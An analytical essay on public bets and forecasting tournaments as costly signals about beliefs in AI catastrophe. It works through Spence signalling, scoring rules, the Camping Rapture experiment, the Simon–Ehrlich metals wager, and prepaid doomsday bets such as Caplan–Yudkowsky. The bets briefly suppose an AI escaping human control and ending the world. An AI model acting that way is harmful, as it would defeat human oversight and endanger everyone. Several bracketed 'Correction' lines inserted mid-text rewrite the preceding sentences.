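# Public bets and forecasting tournaments as costly signals about AI risk

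## What makes a bet or a scored forecast hard to fake

A costly signal is an act that is worth doing for someone who holds a belief but not for someone who only pretends to hold it. In the dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill a large part of humanity, both those who warn of the danger and those who dismiss it have looked for such signals in public bets and forecasting tournaments. In a public bet, two people who disagree stake money on an outcome. In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same questions. At resolution, the organisers compare each forecast with what happened and score it under rules they fixed beforehand.

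A researcher can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%, and an executive can put it near zero, without putting anything at stake. Both may have reasons to shade their estimates, since alarm can bring attention and donations, and reassurance can bring customers. A listener who hears only the two numbers cannot tell which speaker is sincere.

### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed when an act can convey information that words cannot. In his model, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is. Weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and strong workers 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education costs a weak worker y* and a strong worker half as much, counting time and mental strain as well as fees. The weak worker stays away if 2 − y* is less than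 1, and the strong worker studies if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can then infer ability from education, even though education in this model teaches nothing. If y* is below 1, both types get the education, and if it is above 2, neither does.

Applied to beliefs, the condition is:

cost to the sincere < value of being believed < cost to the pretender

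The gap between the two costs does the work. An act that costs everybody the same, however painful, separates nobody.

A bet can serve the same purpose as the diploma. Someone announces an 80% chance of some event but privately believes 20%, and a critic offers an even-money bet of $100. By the speaker's private belief, the bet is worth 0.2 × $100 − 0.8 × $100, an expected loss of $60. Someone who really believed 80% would expect to gain $60. A listener can therefore tell the two apart as long as being believed is worth less than $60 to the pretender. If the publicity is worth $61, the pretender takes the bet too, and the listener learns nothing from seeing it accepted. A bigger stake helps, because this pretender expects to lose 60 cents on every dollar staked. To deter someone who values the publicity at $30,000, the critic has to propose a stake of more than $50,000.

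The odds matter as much as the stake. Every bet has a break-even probability, at which the person taking it expects to gain nothing. For an even-money bet, it is 50%. Anyone who thinks their chance of winning is above 50% should accept, so accepting doesn't show whether they put their chance at 55% or 80%. To back a claim of 80%, they have to risk $80 to win $20.

Hedging, pride and wealth can also make a bet easier to fake. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, recalls two people who each made a bet with the economics blogger Noah Smith and each thought Smith a fool for taking it. Smith had arranged the bets so that he could not lose, so they revealed nothing about his beliefs. Tabarrok thinks this is rare, since most personal bets concern things that nobody can hedge in another market. Tyler Cowen, who writes the same blog, argues that small personal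 bets reward people with pride, "including for some people the pride in betting itself", and compares them to loyalty to a sports team. In Spence's terms, a hedge removes the pretender's cost and pride adds to the reward, so either can make pretending worthwhile. Wealth can do the same, because a loss that would hurt a student may be trivial to an investor.

### Scoring a probability

In a tournament, a scoring formula takes the place of the betting opponent. The most common formula, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather, and would then "hedge" by forecasting something other than what they expected. He proposed a score that gave them no reason to hedge. It is the squared difference between the stated probability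 and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

Take the same pretender, who believes 20% and reports 80%. If the event happens, which the pretender thinks has a one in five chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. The expected score is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.52. An honest report of 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. (Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles both figures and leaves the comparison as it was.)

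In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. The second is uncertainty that no report can remove. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains that there are infinitely many such rules. A proper scoring rule tests the exact probability a person reports, while a bet tests only which side of the break-even probability they are on.

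The squared penalty is weak, though, at the very low probabilities where many forecasts of extinction sit. Someone who believes 1% but reports 0.1% has an expected loss of 0.000081, less than a four-thousandth of the 0.36 in the example above. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, penalizes misreports near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Under that rule, the expected loss from the smaller misreport is about a sixtieth of that from the larger one, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then occurs scores minus infinity.

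Prizes can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. MacKay describes how, in a football forecasting contest that gives everything to the winner, players in second or third place with a few matches left stop reporting their real probabilities and gamble on bold ones. Leaders become more cautious. When MacKay was ahead near the end of a 2010 contest in the mathematics department at York, he submitted more cautious numbers than he had calculated, to protect his lead. Honest reporting requires a reward proportional to the score, and everyone must submit all their forecasts in advance. Participants must also care about the score, because a forecaster who wants a headline and is indifferent to the ranking loses nothing by exaggerating.

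### The case for betting in public

The best-known advocates of public betting are economists at George Mason University, whose aims go beyond catching liars. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, argued that universities reward academics for "telling a good story, rather than for being right", and proposed markets where anyone could bet on how a scientific dispute would end. The paper cites a precedent from about 1651, when physicians shut out by the medical schools offered to bet the established doctors 300 florins. The two groups would divide several hundred poor patients by lot and count the funerals on each side.

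Hanson's other example is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift contemporaries dismissed as impossible. Wegener could have offered a token bet at odds of 1 to 4, claiming at least a 20% chance that he would be proved right. His critics would then have had to let that estimate stand or bet money against it. Economists in Stockholm later tried a version of the idea, and Marginal Revolution's *Gambling can save science* (2015) describes their market for betting on which psychology findings would fail to replicate.

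The movement's slogan, *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, is the title of a post by Tabarrok (2012) about the election forecaster Nate Silver. Tabarrok later explained that bullshitters are more likely to lose their bets, and that "a tax on bullshit reduces its supply" because people who must agree on the terms of a bet think harder and say something definite. For readers of political forecasts, this seems to be the most persuasive part of the case.

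[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The gain in precision is the most persuasive part of the case."]

Vague language has done damage. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the US joint chiefs of staff told President Kennedy the Bay of Pigs invasion had "a fair chance of success". They meant about 30%, but Kennedy allegedly understood the odds to be higher.

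Bryan Caplan makes the strongest claim for betting. In Econlib (2013), he calls bets a very good way of discovering "what people really think" and who is right, and holds that "a betting loser has far more honor" than people who never risk anything on their talk. Cowen objected that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas. Caplan's reply in Bet On It, *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, concedes that the duty also taxes thinking out loud, but only for those who then refuse to back down under criticism. Another Econlib contributor points out that people decline bets for many reasons besides fear of losing. That objection is sound, and it follows from Spence's broad definition of cost. If a sincere person finds gambling distasteful or tedious, betting is costly for them too, and their refusal is little evidence of what they believe.

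### Sincerity, accuracy and truth

Caplan's claim conflates three things that a stake can show separately. A stake may show that speakers are sincere, meaning that they believe the probabilities they state. It may show that they are accurate, meaning that their probabilities tend to match how often events happen. Or it may seem to show that the claim itself is true. A crank can be sincere and stake everything he owns. Someone who announces 80% while believing 20% may turn out to be right about the event. And when an accurate forecaster says 80%, the event should still fail to happen one time in five.

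A single bet at suitable odds is mostly evidence that the bettor is sincere. Showing accuracy takes a record of bets, as Caplan accepts in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, where he compares one win to one tennis match and a betting record to a ranking. He offers his own 14 wins out of 14 as evidence of superior judgment, but a count of wins is weak evidence unless the odds are also known. If all 14 bets had been coin flips, the chance of winning them all by luck would be 1 in 16,384. Someone who accepts only bets with a 90% chance of winning, at fair odds, will win 14 in a row about 23% of the time with no special insight.

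Hanson reports that the weather forecaster Piers Corbyn made about 25 bets a month against a bookmaker for six months and won 80% of them, with an average return above 90% per bet. Hanson put the odds against luck between 200 to 1 and 10²⁰ to 1, depending on how independent the bets were.

### Where superforecasters come from

The strongest records of accuracy come from tournaments. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events and scored them with the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, the team of psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on about 500 events. In an earlier study, Tetlock had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who struggled to beat simple statistical models. He had to promise those experts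 anonymity, so none of them risked their reputation.

Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in elite teams. This also tested whether they were skilled or lucky, because if they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that their scores did not. In the second year, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Mellers and colleagues found that the best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts.

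Some of the superforecasters' advantage came from their treatment, which included a flattering label and able teammates. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet know how the same people would have done without the label. The questions were also short-range, typically resolving within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. One asked whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. A superforecaster is thus a generalist with an unusually good record on near-term questions, and that record does not show whether the skill carries over to forecasting the fate of humanity over a century.

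### When nobody can collect

Even someone who sincerely believes human extinction is likely should expect to lose money by betting on it, because they can't collect if they win. Suppose two people make an even-money bet of $100 on whether humanity will die out by some date. The one who bets on extinction pays $100 if humanity survives and collects nothing if it doesn't. If that person believes extinction is 80% likely, they expect to lose $20. A pretender who believes it is only 20% likely expects to lose $80. If publicity from the bet is worth between $20 and $80 to either of them, the bet could still separate them, since only the sincere pessimist would gain by taking it. But a sincere pessimist with no use for publicity should refuse.

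The sceptic's side is a worse signal because the sceptic collects $100 in every future where the bet is settled. Someone who secretly thought extinction 80% likely would still gladly take it. Caplan, who has bet against an AI apocalypse, remarked in Econlib (2017) that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect afterwards whatever the cause. In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays first and gets the money back with a premium if the world survives, so the pessimist at least has money to spend in the meantime.

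Markets have the same problem. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes trading tickets to a stocked shelter, whose price should rise with the perceived danger while there are still people to trade them. One reader replied that whoever held power in such a crisis would confiscate the tickets. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* argues that the main problem is instead that people are irrational about such risks and a market can do little to correct them. Rare events provide few corrections. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in fifty years, and if it doesn't, someone who had called it impossible would look right throughout.

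Tournaments can reward forecasts of extinction only by scoring something else. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The most important questions may take decades to resolve, while quicker ones may have little to do with the danger. They propose combining forecasts of short-run warning signs, which organisers can score against events, with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

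## Two wagers on catastrophe before AI

In May 2011, four economists offered followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping a choice between $5 at once and as much as $500 in four weeks (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues 2012, *The Economics of Faith*). Camping's date for Judgment Day fell in between, so a follower who was certain of it would have no use for the later payment. The offer therefore tested belief in the end of the world without anyone having to collect on a bet afterwards.

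### Five dollars now or $500 after the Rapture

Camping was president of Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States. He taught that on 21 May 2011 God would carry the saved to heaven in the Rapture, and that everyone else would live through five months of chaos until God destroyed the world on 21 October. He used numerology to arrive at the year. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC, read the seven days' warning in Genesis as a second prophecy, and took each day to stand for a thousand years, which gave 2011. The network spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity and put up 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

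Journalists reported that some followers were spending their savings or winding down their businesses. These acts were expensive, but other believers could see and admire them, so they might have been partly for show. The economists wanted to study decisions that followers made in private.

The researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May and recruited people as they left. On 14 May they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, for comparison. Adventists share much of the followers' theology, and their church grew out of a movement that expected Judgment Day in 1843, but they now hold that nobody can know the date. Each participant got $5 in cash, and the researchers gave another $3 to the participant's organisation. About half the people who read the consent form declined. Some in both groups thought the exercise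 was too much like gambling or work on the Sabbath, so the sample probably missed some of the strictest believers. The researchers also dropped four of their 27 Family Radio recruits, two because they turned out to be only observers and two because they were a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment. That left 23 followers and 29 Adventists.

Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls, marked with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. Anyone who preferred the $5 to all of them circled a box instead. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. In half the design it had a 50% chance of counting, and in the other half a 6% chance (four heads in a row). If it counted, they drew a ball from a bag. A participant who had circled the sum on the ball got a cheque for that amount, dated four weeks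 ahead, and anyone else got a cheque for $5 that day. Since the ball alone determined the size of the later payment, nobody could gain by misstating the lowest sum they would wait for.

The median Adventist would wait for $7, and the average amount required was about $20, which is roughly the impatience that laboratory studies find. Of the 23 followers, 22 turned down every sum up to $500, and the other required $200 to wait.

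Augenblick and colleagues turned these choices into probabilities. A person who doesn't mind risk is indifferent between the two payments when

5 = δ × p × V

where V is the lowest later sum they would accept, p is their probability that the world will carry on, and δ is the discount they apply for waiting a month. The median Adventist gives δ = 5/7. For a follower with V = $500, p comes to 1.4%, so that follower's belief in the prophecy was at least 98.6%. By the same formula, even the follower who would have taken $200 was 96.5% sure. The first figure is a minimum because most followers might have refused $5,000 as well. Ethics rules kept the researchers from offering such large sums.

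This tests sincerity better than most public bets do. The answers were anonymous, so a pretender had little to gain by being believed, and pretending cost money. For someone willing to wait for any sum above $5, the draw was worth $79 on average. A pretender who refused every delayed sum therefore gave up an average of about $37 in the 50% group and less than $5 in the 6% group. The followers' choices did not differ significantly between the two groups.

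The researchers had varied the odds to test whether belief would weaken as it cost followers more money. Their model adapts Pascal's wager. If only complete faith earns heaven, a person may choose to believe completely and accept some bad financial decisions, and those who are close to doubting should stop believing when the cost rises. With 23 followers and such small sums, the experiment could easily have missed an effect like that. If the model is right, though, the 98.6% is an unusual kind of probability, because a follower who felt that circling a later sum would itself betray a lack of faith could have refused without weighing the odds. The followers seem sincere to me either way, but I wouldn't rely on the exact number.

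[Correction: the last sentence above should read: "The evidence of sincerity holds either way, but the exact number is less secure."]

The method also depends on the predicted date of the catastrophe. The Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day coming within their lifetimes at about 40% on average, which most people would consider extreme. Holding that belief cost them almost nothing in this experiment, because they assigned very little of that probability to the next four weeks.

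The followers had passed about as strict a test of sincerity as anyone has devised for an apocalyptic belief, but the Rapture did not come on 21 May as they had predicted. Augenblick and colleagues collected 1,538 posts from an online forum of believers, covering the month before and the month after. Two hours after the Rapture was due to begin, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. New dates kept appearing until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

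### The price of five metals

Julian Simon clearly won the bet he made with Paul Ehrlich in 1980, but his win is poor evidence for his theory.

Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, had predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would outrun the supply of food and other resources. He once wrote that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, believed that shortages correct themselves because high prices lead people to use less, recycle, look for new supplies and invent substitutes, and in the end the price falls below where it started. He offered to take the bet on England or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that raw materials would not rise in price in the long run. The price of raw materials was a stand-in outcome, something observable that people bet on because they cannot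 settle a bet on the catastrophe itself.

Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the date. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the two sides made a notional purchase of $200 of each metal at September 1980 prices and compared its value with that at September 1990 prices, adjusted for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the basket had become more expensive, and Ehrlich's side would pay if it had become cheaper. A clause cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* reports that Simon cut the stake from $10,000 to $1,000 after the other side had agreed to the larger sum, on the grounds that the principle mattered more than the money.

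These terms made Simon's side the riskier one. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) compares his position to a short sale, in which an investor profits if an asset loses value. Prices cannot fall below zero, so Ehrlich and his two partners could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 money, while Simon's possible loss had no upper limit.

However, neither stake is strong evidence of sincerity. A person who privately expected metal prices to stay flat could have taken either side, expecting to lose nothing, and enjoyed the publicity. *ECON*, an account of the wager on an internet mailing list, describes Ehrlich as eager for a chance to draw attention to the state of the world. He wrote that he accepted "before other greedy people jump in". He very probably believed that metals would become scarce, but his published work is better evidence of that than his third of $1,000.

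By 1990 all five metals had become cheaper in real terms. According to Our World in Data, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by about 20%, while nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper. In October, Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07. It came with a sheet of metal prices but no letter, according to *The Bet* (Weeks, 2014), a review of Paul Sabin's history of the wager. HumanProgress calculates that the basket fell by 36% in real terms, which would be about $360 on a $1,000 stake. That appears to match the cheque once converted into 1990 dollars, because US consumer prices rose by nearly 60% over the decade.

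[Correction: the last sentence above should read: "The two figures agree if the cheque was in 1990 dollars, because US consumer prices rose by nearly 60% over the decade."]

Many people thought the result settled the whole argument about limits to growth. According to The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, the journalist John Tierney wrote a long article for the *New York Times* magazine that cast Simon as the hero and Ehrlich as the villain. The story then entered most textbooks of environmental economics. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, complain that people in parts of the political spectrum treat the result as "concrete proof" that scarcity is not an important problem.

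### Who would have won in other decades

Hanson was wrong, at least about the twentieth century, when he wrote in 1995 that almost anyone who had bet as Simon did in the previous two centuries would have won. An early check by McClintick and Emmett in 2005 found that Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins, and also a single bet covering the whole century.

Kiel and colleagues calculated who would have won the ten-year bet for each starting year from 1900 to 1998. They used US Geological Survey prices for the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of these 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of 84 bets lasting 25 years. The decade he actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for his side, and the best for it was 1998 to 2008.

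The figure of 61.6% doesn't show that Ehrlich was right, because it is compatible with metal prices that have no trend. The 99 periods overlap heavily, since the bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with the bet starting in 1951. The record contains only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses 38% of the time.

HumanProgress reran the bet with data up to 2019 and reached the opposite result by changing two things. It divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers to measure how long someone must work to buy them. On that measure, Simon wins about 54% of the time. It also left out the years when the United States was at war, in keeping with the clause in the contract, which raises his share to 69.9% of 73 bets.

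The first change is reasonable if the question is whether people can afford more metal, and over the century they clearly could. But Simon and Ehrlich agreed to adjust for inflation, and wages have risen much faster than prices in general, so measuring in hours of work favours Simon. The second change is harder to defend because it counts the War on Terror as a war. This probably removes many of the bets that ended during the surge in commodity prices after 2000, when Ehrlich's side did best.

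Emmett and Grabowski instead asked what each man could have known in 1980, and concluded that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully built portfolio. Our World in Data looked at each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a fairly even split. The winner therefore depends on the starting year, the choice of metals and the measure used, which have little to do with whether humanity is running out of resources.

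### What one decade could show

Metal prices respond to recessions, cartels, speculation and political upheaval in mining countries as well as to scarcity. Over ten years, these other influences can easily outweigh a slow trend. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that real prices rise by an average of 1% a year if Ehrlich is right and fall by 1% a year if Simon is right, while random shocks move them by about 15% in a typical year. After a decade, the trend would have moved the price by about 10%, but the combined shocks would typically have moved it by 15% × √10, or about 47%. Prices would fall in about 58% of decades if Simon were right and in 42% if Ehrlich were right.

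Simon's win should therefore leave someone who began undecided between the two theories only 58% confident in his. Taking into account that prices fell by 36% raises that to about 60%. If the shocks don't fade with time, even a century-long bet would raise that person's confidence only to about 75%. Betting on five metals instead of one helps less than it seems to, because a boom or a recession tends to move all their prices together. A single winning bet about AI deserves the same caution when luck can affect the outcome more than the disputed trend does.

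Simon lost a bet too. In 1996 he bet the forestry professor David South $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over five years. The price rose, and Simon paid early, in 1997. Few people treat that loss as a refutation of his theory, and they are right not to.

Better evidence was always available in long-run price data. Our World in Data reports that the five metals cost about as much in recent years as in 1900, after inflation, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. That fits Simon's account of how people respond to shortages far better than Ehrlich's prediction of steeply rising prices. But this evidence covers only metals, and Ehrlich's main fear was famine.

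The two men tried to arrange a second bet but failed. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed betting that 15 trends would get worse between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide levels, global temperature, air pollution in Asia and the gap between rich and poor. Simon refused because, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026), the trends were too disconnected from human welfare. He said it was like predicting that athletes would perform better at the next Olympics and then being asked to bet on the condition of the track.

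*Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) found that the first decade favoured Ehrlich and Schneider on the trends that can be measured satisfactorily. Simon would probably have lost money, but the loss would have been little evidence against his theory, because a bet can only help to decide between two theories if they predict different results. He had never denied that carbon dioxide would rise, and he expected some of the other trends himself, such as less cropland per person, because farms were becoming more productive.

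Ehrlich did not change his mind after 1990. Meadows quotes him as saying, "The bet doesn't mean anything." He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich was right that one decade proved little, although he had chosen the metals and the decade himself. He still expected the prices to rise "eventually", but no bet could prove that prediction wrong because it had no date.

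## Prepaid bets on the end of the world

A prepaid bet can be about catastrophe itself because the optimist pays the pessimist up front and is repaid, with a premium, only if the world survives. Simon and Ehrlich instead bet on metal prices as a stand-in for catastrophe.

### Three bets about AI

Bryan Caplan made the best-known of these bets in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger from AI. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless an AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so he would win even if a disaster killed nine people in ten. If everyone appears to be alive, Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that they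 live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement, copied the idea on a larger scale. Most of his donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports work on AI safety, but he had come to believe that donations to help animals did more good. He guessed that the annual risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million, so he looked for someone who was very worried about AI and found Greg Colbourn. Grilo (2024) reports in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was at most five years away and put the chance that it would bring doom at about 90%.

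Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo can take the money himself or name an organisation to receive it, and he currently favours The Humane League, an animal charity.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Colbourn, whose name he spells "Colburn", had accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky. Caplan has paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. According to Caplan, nobody else had tried to make the bet with him in the nine years since the first one.

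### What the pessimist has to believe

In all three bets, the pessimist repays twice what the optimist paid. Call the first payment X, the number of years until repayment T, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) r. To have 2X ready in T years, the pessimist would need to invest 2X / (1 + r)^T today. But they expect to owe the money only if the world survives, which they think has a probability of 1 − p. They break even when

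X = (1 − p) × 2X / (1 + r)^T

and therefore when

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

Anyone who thinks the end of the world is more likely than a bet's break-even probability should expect to gain by accepting the bet. For Yudkowsky's 13-year bet, that probability is about 35% at a real interest rate of 2%. For Colbourn's, it is about 40%, based on Grilo's assumptions that repayment was 3.67 years away and that he could otherwise earn a real return of 5% a year in a fund of global shares, the average for such shares from 1900 to 2022.

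| Bet | Paid first | Owed if the world survives, before inflation | Due | Break-even at 2% | Break-even at 5% | Optimist's real return if repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | $100 in 2017 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 35% | 6% | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo–Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 46% | 40% | 21% a year |
| Caplan–Colbourn | $250 in 2026 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | about 46% | about 40% | at least 19% a year |

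The interest rate matters most for Yudkowsky's bet because the bet lasts so long. At 5.5% a year, $100 doubles in 13 years without any bet, so the break-even probability of doom falls to zero. That is why Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought such a rise unlikely, though much more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Even at 5%, a pessimist who invested the $100 would expect to come out ahead if they put the chance of doom at only 6%.

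Over less than four years, interest matters much less. Caplan thinks the 2026 bet is a much better deal for him than the original because he expects to double his money in a third of the time. He adds that pessimists should think their side has improved too, because AI has developed faster than most people expected in 2017. But at 2% interest, they need to put the chance of extinction before 2030 above 46% to gain from the newer bet, compared with 35% for the original.

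The optimists' beliefs are just as hard to infer from the terms. Grilo calculated that the bet would be worthwhile if he could expect to receive 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%. If there is a 90% chance that Colbourn pays if the world survives, anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 34% could profitably take Grilo's side. The bet would therefore suit someone who thought the risk was one in four as well as someone who thought it was one in ten million.

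Paying in advance makes scepticism harder to fake than in an ordinary bet on extinction, because the sceptic gives up money they could have spent before the end. Someone in Grilo's place who privately thought extinction 80% likely would expect to lose about €6,700. Grilo's own sacrifice was probably smaller than the sum suggests. He was used to giving away several thousand dollars a year, until recently to AI safety, and said the bet felt much like making a big donation.

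### A bet or a loan?

Commenting on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. He thought the bet was just a loan without the public debate. He suggested that the money hardly mattered and that the purpose was to put two prominent intellectuals on record where people would notice.

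Sumner's objection is correct. Suppose the pessimist could borrow X from a bank at a real interest rate of b. The expected repayment would be (1 − p) × X(1 + b)^T to the bank, compared with (1 − p) × 2X to the optimist. Both include the factor 1 − p, so the probability of doom, p, doesn't affect which is cheaper. The bet is cheaper if the bank's interest would more than double the debt by the due date, and otherwise the loan is.

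For Yudkowsky, the bet was equivalent to a loan at 5.5% a year after inflation. Few banks would lend a private person money for 13 years without security at a rate that low, so someone who needed cash might have wanted the bet even if they saw no danger in AI.

Colbourn's terms were much worse. In the comments under Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman told Colbourn that the bet was a bad one given Colbourn's own beliefs. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 in four years. If the world ended, he would owe nothing on either the bet or the loan.

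Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get loans only by pledging cryptocurrency through services such as Aave, where the interest was about 10% and might rise above 15%. But €10,000 borrowed for 3.67 years grows to about €14,200 at 10% and €16,700 at 15%, both well below the €20,000 plus inflation he owes Grilo. His reply works better for the five-year bets he preferred, since a debt that doubles in five years carries a real interest rate of about 15%. He said he had made an exception on timing to get the first bet of its kind agreed. The borrower can also lose the collateral on a crypto-backed loan, a risk the bet does not carry.

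In another reply, Colbourn said he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, through a few successful start-ups or a rise in cryptocurrency. This undermines the bet as evidence of his beliefs about AI. For an investor who can double their money before the repayment date, the break-even probability is zero or less, so the bet is attractive even if extinction is impossible. Stein-Perlman had pointed out that such an investor would be betting on high returns and "not really on doom".

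Colbourn said he accepted the bet mainly because it would help prevent a catastrophe. He thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. Someone who put the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at 5% could agree with that and take the bet to finance a donation, if they expected the danger to come later and wanted to fund the campaign early.

### Security and trust

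An optimist who doubts that the pessimist will pay may ask for security, but locking up the money cancels the pessimist's benefit. Suppose a pessimist has €20,000 and wants PauseAI to have €10,000. They could donate €10,000 and keep the rest, or they could lock up the whole €20,000 as a guarantee for a prepaid bet in which an optimist makes the donation. If the world ends, the pessimist will have had €10,000 to spend beforehand if they donated, but nothing if they bet. If the world survives, a pessimist who bet loses the locked €20,000 to the optimist, while one who donated still has whatever they did not spend. Betting can leave the pessimist better off than donating only if the world survives and the locked money has more than doubled in the meantime.

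Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Colbourn in an earlier exchange, and several people repeated it under Grilo's post. Colbourn answered that he would get back any security beyond what he owed. He also already planned to hold about half his money for the long term, because he gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. This explains how he could afford to lock money up, but not why he would do better by betting than by giving PauseAI the money himself.

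He had looked for other ways to guarantee payment. He had received advice that a contract with his house as collateral would probably not be enforceable. An escrow agent, who holds the money until the bet ends, would need both sides' trust and would tie up his funds. Automated contracts on a blockchain would require collateral worth far more than the debt, in case cryptocurrency prices fell. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved.

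Some people make large bets with only their reputations as security. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people staked $60,000 against $240,000 from two others without escrow. But reputation is poor security when the borrower expects humanity to die out soon, because they have little reason to worry about being known for not repaying.

Counterparty risk, the chance that the loser will not or cannot pay, is unusually awkward in a prepaid bet. A reader of Caplan's announcement remarked that Yudkowsky's credit risk was probably related to how devoted he was to his views on AI. A sincere pessimist has good reason to spend the money before the world ends, while someone feigning pessimism expects to repay it and has reason to save. Optimists who care only about getting their money back should therefore prefer to bet against an insincere pessimist.

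One commenter under Grilo's post took this reasoning further. The commenter was wary of such bets because someone who was almost certain of doom and wanted to prevent it should spend everything on prevention, and worry about their reputation only if the world survived. Colbourn replied that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", and that people who sacrificed the common good for short-term gain had created the danger. Grilo found Colbourn's altruism reassuring. He also expected the world to look about as risky in 2027 as it did in 2024, so he didn't think Colbourn would become desperate enough to default.

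### What the stakes reveal

Faking Yudkowsky's side of the bet with Caplan would have been cheap. At 2% interest, a debt of $200 due in 13 years is worth about $155 today, so someone privately certain that the world would survive could pose as a pessimist for $55, or for about $215 on the terms Caplan gave Colbourn in 2026. Either price is low for a public figure who wants attention. Silas Barta, another reader of Caplan's announcement, mocked people who signal their sincerity about the most serious matters with sums that are trivial next to their income.

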